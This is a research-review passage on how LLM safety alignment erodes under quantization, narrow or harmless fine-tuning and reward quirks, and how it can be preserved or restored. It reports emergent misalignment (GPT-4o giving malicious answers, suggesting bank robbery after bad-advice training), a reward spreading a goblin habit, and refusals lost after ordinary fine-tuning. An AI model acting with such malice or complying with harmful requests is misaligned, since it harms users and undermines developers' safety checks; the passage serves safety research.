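Ordinary safety training has held up better than unlearning in most tests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) applied five quantization methods to three chat models and excluded one combination that produced only nonsense, which left 14 quantized models. On one set of harmful prompts, five of the 14 gave fewer harmful answers than the original models, three gave the same number and six gave more. The largest increase was 2.7 percentage points.

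*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) likewise found both better and worse results for Qwen3-4B. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found clearer harm in Llama-2-7B-Chat with AWQ, a widely used method that rounds most carefully where errors would matter most. The table gives the rates of harmful output in the three studies. Al Hakim and colleagues' figures come from a second set of prompts. The prompts and judges differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

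| Study and model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hakim and colleagues, Gemma-7B | 5.4% | 7.7% | 8.0–8.3% |
| Al Hakim and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% | 5.6–6.5% | 6.0–6.7% |
| Al Hakim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2% | 3.3–3.6% | 3.4–3.6% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0–19.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 29.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

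At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B's harmful rate fell as low as 11% with AWQ and rose as high as 19% with a plainer method. The increase amounts to 13 answers out of 300 and could be chance. The plainer method also raised the rate at which the model went along with requests to deceive, from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

Chen and colleagues started from a high rate of harmful answers because of their sampling settings. The full-precision Llama model gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time with standard settings and 29.8% with looser sampling. Quantizing it to 4 bits added another 12.6 points. Chen and colleagues also tested methods that fine-tune the model while quantizing it, but those results mix the effects of rounding and further training.

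Some losses were larger. In Al Hakim and colleagues' study, quantizing Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ, another common 4-bit method, reduced its share of safe responses from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic and from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean. Qwen2.5-7B's share hardly changed in English but fell by 7 percentage points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. Chat models usually get less safety training in these languages, so their refusals there may have smaller margins, though nobody measured this. Nonsensical replies, which the researchers didn't count as safe, may also explain part of the drop.

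*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, even though the model's accuracy on medical questions held up best in the study. The choice of model mattered more than the precision, since refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or improved trustworthiness.

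In very small models, a loss of safety can be hard to separate from general breakdown. Agnihotri and colleagues' 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7%. But 42% of its responses were incoherent, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

### Steering the rounding away from the base model

Most quantization methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible, and treat all errors alike. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, added a term that penalizes resemblance to the base model. Before rounding, their method adjusts the network to minimize

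> KL(tuned ‖ quantized) − 0.75 × KL(base ‖ quantized)

The first part pulls the quantized model towards the tuned model on the tuned model's 500 most likely tokens. The second pushes it away from the base model on the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the base and tuned models. The method needs only a small sample of ordinary text and no safety data.

Wee and colleagues' main results come from a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safe conduct, which measures whether a model recognizes the safe option, not how often it refuses. All the quantized models in the table use 4 bits for both weights and activations, which removes more precision than quantizing the weights alone.

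| Model | Base | Tuned | Simple rounding | Best earlier method | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 37.5% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 35.9% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 36.5% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The added term recovered about half of what Llama-3.1 had lost under the best earlier method, but very little of what Qwen2 had lost. The weight of 0.75 was the best of five the researchers tried on this same test, and the other four gave Llama-3.1 scores between 58.1% and 59.0%. Simple rounding left all three models well below their own base models, so it had damaged them rather than undoing their post-training.

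### Small margins and low base probabilities

These studies show that quantization can destroy behaviour that post-training put in place. A token that was unlikely under the base model can still lead the alternatives by a large margin in the finished model, so the results don't imply that behaviour with a low base probability is lost first.

The table compares four trained choices between two tokens. The third column shows the result if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 nat. The last column shows the result if rounding instead erases 40% of the log-odds shift from training.

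| Base probability → trained probability | Margin after training | Chance that noise flips it | Probability after losing 40% of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 → 0.55 | 0.2 | 42% | 51% |
| 0.0001 → 0.55 | 0.2 | 42% | 3% |
| 0.45 → 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0002% | 94% |
| 0.0001 → 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0002% | 28% |

If quantization only adds noise, the base probability makes no difference once the trained model's margin is known. A behaviour that training raised from 0.0001 to 0.99 would then be far safer than one it raised from 0.45 to 0.55. If quantization instead erases part of what training did, the base probability matters a great deal, because the model moves back towards its original behaviour.

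The 40% is only an illustration, and rounding may not erase the same share of every shift. Raising the probability of a very unlikely token may require larger weight changes, which survive rounding better. In that case, the behaviour that was least likely in the base model could be the most durable.

None of these studies shows that quantization removes behaviour with a low base probability first. The unlearning study comes closest, because its models had known the forgotten material well. One model could recite the Harry Potter passages almost perfectly before unlearning, so failing to recite them was very unlikely at the start, and quantization brought much of the recitation back. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare this with behaviour that had been likely from the start, and all their unlearning methods used unusually small updates. Wee and colleagues had the base, tuned and quantized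 versions of each model, but they reported overall scores and didn't sort the lost behaviour by its base probability.

Counting lost tokens wouldn't show whether vanishing updates caused the loss. For the same reward gap, a behaviour that was unlikely in the base model ends up with a smaller margin, so it could disappear first for that reason alone. Researchers would have to compare tokens that have the same margin in the finished model but different base probabilities, quantizing the weights in one test and only the KV cache in another. If the tokens with low base probabilities flipped more often when the weights were quantized, but not when the cache was, vanishing updates would be the likely cause.

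## New situations and later training

A deployed model receives prompts unlike those in its training, and developers often train it further. If behaviour that depends on unlikely tokens is hard to predict, it may appear in situations where nobody rewarded it. Later training should also erase this behaviour sooner than other behaviour if it is brittle.

### A reward for goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

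The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problems without those words.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. This would happen if training raised the logits of creature words by about the same amount everywhere. A rare token's probability would then grow by about the same factor whether it started at 0.00001 or 0.001. The habit would spread to every context but remain much more noticeable where it was already common.

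Developers may also reuse a model's outputs as training data, which can strengthen a habit and pass it on. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to talk about creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

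OpenAI didn't report base probabilities, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the base model considered these words unlikely. "Goblin" is a rare word overall, but it may be fairly likely halfway through a playful metaphor about a software bug. If the 175% rise was uniform, it amounts to a shift of only about 1 nat, compared with the 11.4 nats needed to raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.9. The case shows that a rewarded habit can spread beyond the context in which it was rewarded and that users can notice quite a small shift, but not that the habit spread because its words were unlikely.

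### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a more serious kind of spread when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

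In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than an example answer, so the researchers suspect that the training drew on a representation of bad conduct that the network already had.

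To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They fitted it on GPT-4o's pretraining data, then checked which features became more active after the bad training. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

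In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation that treats each training example as evidence about which of the network's many characters the assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious assistant more probable. If the user asked for insecure code, the same answer is not evidence of malice. Consistent with this, training on prompts that make this request prevents the broad effect.

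On this account, surprising generalization doesn't require unlikely tokens. The base model can assign high probability to every token of an insecure program, even though the program as a whole is evidence of a particular kind of author.

The best causal evidence comes from Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. The difference in the network's activity defined a small set of directions that represent who is speaking. These directions were largely the same across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code. Removing them from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced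 misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it didn't separate the broad lesson from the narrow one. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show where the directions came from.

### Where the characters come from

Other studies link later behaviour to pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a pretrained model's activity on a prompt helped predict how aligned its answer would be after post-training and narrow fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial setting where the researchers controlled all the pretraining data and varied how much of that data showed the misaligned behaviour. For a task that was hard to learn, more exposure to the behaviour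 in pretraining made the effects of later narrow training spread further.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misalignment in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. A model's familiarity with villains is evidently not enough, and the training examples also need a form, or perhaps a machine-written style, that connects the villain to the assistant.

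Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before any bad training, they measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts in the model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer became after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told a model to act evil, harmfulness was not consistently related to distance. The training also caused much less misalignment when they rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice.

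These results are evidence against a complete change of character. They're compatible with a change that is strongest in contexts like the training data, which would also describe the goblins. Both accounts predict the spread from structure that existed before the narrow training, and neither refers to unlikely tokens.

Starting tendencies may matter more in some kinds of training than in others. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it, but in their supervised fine-tuning experiments, safety training made no clear difference. This contrast would be expected if on-policy training can reward only what a model already produces.

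The size of the effect remains uncertain. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause of the broad spread is still contested. It also distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, in which a model does what a harmful request asks but shows no malice elsewhere.

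### The argument from elasticity

The usual evidence that later training undoes alignment is that models stop refusing requests they used to refuse. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that later training undoes alignment because alignment uses so little data. They treat a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A program with limited capacity compressing several datasets does best by favouring the largest.

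Their theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset, standing for pretraining, a much smaller one, standing for alignment, and a third that is smaller still, standing for later fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the model gets worse at compressing both of the others. If the pretraining set is k times the size of the alignment set, compression of the alignment set worsens about k times as fast. Ji and colleagues call this *elasticity* and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

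> force ∝ size of the dataset × change in KL divergence from that dataset

With 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model would move about 10,000 times as far from the alignment data.

The theorem assumes that the datasets are unrelated and that the model learned all three together. In practice, the model trains on them one after another with different learning rates, so the last dataset can have far more influence than its size suggests. The argument also doesn't use the base model's probabilities. A dataset's influence fades quickly because the dataset is small, however likely the base model considered its answers.

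Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They first fine-tuned Llama base models in three steps and saved the model after each. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which suggests that returning a model to its earlier behaviour is easier than moving it forward. But some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier versions may simply have written more predictable text.

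They then trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, followed by 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first training started out better, but they declined faster and ended up worse. The decline later slowed, and the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

This looks like a pull back towards pretraining, but it fits the spring formula poorly, because a larger alignment dataset should act as a stiffer spring and move less. The later examples also taught the opposite behaviour, so the experiment can't show what neutral training would do.

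*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this work and finds that the choice of examples matters as well as their number. Examples that differ sharply from the aligned model's predictions cause the most reversion. They resemble the confident conflicts that Diao and colleagues blamed for forgetting.

### When the later training is harmless

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied later training that doesn't oppose alignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a small amount of ordinary instruction data that contained no harmful content or refusals. Some copies had first received extra safety training, after which they gave no harmful answers on the test. After the ordinary fine-tuning, every copy answered more than half of the harmful requests.

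More safety data helped only somewhat. Llama gave harmful answers to 86% of the requests after training on 256 extra safety examples, and to 60% after training on about 10,000. Qwen's figures were 72% and 68%, both slightly worse than the 64% for the copy with no extra safety training.

This fine-tuning did unusual damage to the model's general abilities. The original Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones, the same amount of data did far less harm to refusals, although this protection weakened with more data. Tan, Song and colleagues also used LoRA in *Q-realign* (2026), and only about 3% of an older Llama model's answers were harmful after fine-tuning on harmless data. Harmless training can therefore weaken refusals a lot or hardly at all, depending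 on how developers do it.

The weakened models kept the ability to refuse. Guo and colleagues tracked the internal signals for refusing and complying through the layers of the Llama network. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal grew larger. When they made answers begin with a short apology, without changing the weights, harmful answers fell from 60% to 2% in the Llama copy with the most safety training and from 86% to 35% in the copy with 256 safety examples.

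They also copied the aligned model's final-layer activity into the weakened model, which restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the damage is in the final layer. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the model does almost nothing after the final layer except convert its activity into logits, so the copied activity would determine the next token wherever the damage was.

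### Safety in the first few tokens

An opening apology can have a large effect because safety training mostly changes the beginning of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed this with base models. On a set of harmful requests, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.

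They then compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each position in harmful answers. The KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that chat training mostly changes how answers open. It also shows that the aligned model's predictions stay close to the base model's once a harmful answer has begun.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse beyond the first few tokens of a response. People who write demonstrations don't begin to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once hardly ever produces the beginning of a harmful response, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow.

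Qi and colleagues therefore made 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and abruptly turns into a refusal. Almost nobody writes such incoherent text, so a base model must give the switch a very low probability. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones, made the switch more likely and the model's safety more robust. When the researchers varied the sampling settings to look for failures, 11% of the trained model's answers were harmful, compared with 55% before the training. The model also lost less of its safety when it was later fine-tuned on harmless data, and the training hardly changed its score for general helpfulness.

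Later training methods also affect more than the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, and that much of the gain came well past the opening. Shallow changes therefore result from how developers usually train models, and better training can avoid them.

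### Protecting the opening

If harmless fine-tuning does its damage at the first few tokens, holding those tokens steady should prevent it. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving each token in the new training data a weight:

> weight = 2σ( −β × ln[ tuned(token) / aligned(token) ] )

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The weight starts at 1 and falls as fine-tuning makes the token more likely than it was under the aligned model. With β = 2, a rise of 1 nat cuts the weight to 0.24, so training soon stops pushing. With β = 0.1 the weight is still 0.95. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

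The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before fine-tuning. The task score measures word overlap with a reference answer for the first two tasks and accuracy for mathematics.

| New task | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, opening protected | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
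| Summarizing conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Protecting five positions prevented most of the loss with little effect on task scores, except in mathematics, where there was little loss to prevent and the task score fell by four points. The protection mattered less for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, because ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks never took its rate above 3%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found larger losses from mathematics training in newer models, though smaller than those from harmful data. It also describes another way to limit such losses.

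### Putting alignment back

*TRACE* (2026) sorts the methods for handling this problem by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Repair after fine-tuning often takes little data. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 10 safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after the short fine-tuning run, and 50 did so after a run with 5,000 harmless examples.

Some repairs need no further training of this kind. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats part of each fine-tuning update as random noise and removes it. The method is meant to recover lost abilities, but it also restored safety in Llama models, even though its settings were chosen without safety data. Tan and colleagues repair a model while quantizing it. They fit simple classifiers that separate harmful from harmless requests in the aligned model's internal activity, then choose quantization settings that restore the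 separation in the fine-tuned model. Across training sets with up to 20% harmful examples, the average harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task.

Tan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning blurred the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless requests, especially when the data included harmful examples. Guo and colleagues' view that the model's knowledge stays intact while its output is damaged may therefore hold only for fine-tuning on harmless data.

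Emergent misalignment seems just as easy to reverse, though sometimes only in part. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work from the same year in which harmless fine-tuning removed misalignment only on general tests, and the model was still misaligned on prompts that resembled the original bad training. A developer who tests only with general questions could wrongly conclude that such a model was fixed.

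### Why alignment reverts

Refusals may be easy to lose because they were unlikely under the base model, because safety training used little data, or because it changed only a few token positions. Ordinary safety training has all three features, so their effects are hard to separate.

The evidence is best for the few positions as the cause, because Qi and colleagues intervened on them directly. Protecting the opening preserved refusals even though the model's base probabilities and the amount of its safety training were unchanged. Openings are so exposed because nearly all harmless training examples begin by complying, so they push the model towards compliance at the same place. For example, if a model refuses with a probability of 0.99 and this push moves the log-odds by 6 nats towards compliance, the probability of refusal falls to 0.20, and the rest of the answer follows from the opening.

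The evidence that the amount of data matters is weaker. Guo and colleagues' models gained little from about 40 times as many safety examples, and Ji and colleagues' models fell faster after more positive training. Neither result refutes elasticity, since 10,000 examples are still very few compared with a pretraining corpus. But the results suggest that developers can't fix the problem just by adding more of the same refusals. The type of data may matter more, as the lasting effects of some midtraining documents also suggest.

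The evidence that behaviour with a low base probability is easier to lose in later training is only circumstantial. Guo and colleagues found that the same short run of ordinary fine-tuning reduced science knowledge far less than refusals. Llama's accuracy on science questions fell from 91% to 77%, and Qwen's from 96% to 91%. The models had known most of those answers before the researchers trained them on the subject, so this could mean that behaviour with a high starting probability lasts longer. But the difference could also arise because refusals depend on whether the model opens with an apology, while science answers don't.

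Two findings count against low base probability as the main reason refusals disappear in later training. Qi and colleagues' abrupt refusals were extremely unlikely text, and training on them made safety last longer. Training can also restore refusals about as quickly as it removes them. If refusals disappeared because the network was returning to its pretraining distribution, 10 examples shouldn't be enough to restore them.

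Low base probability could still contribute, because the same reward would leave the behaviour with a smaller logit margin. A return to the base model's behaviour is also hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. A chat model that starts to answer harmful requests may be reverting to what the base model would have done, or it may be generalizing from new examples in which the assistant always complies. Its score on a safety test would be the same in both cases.
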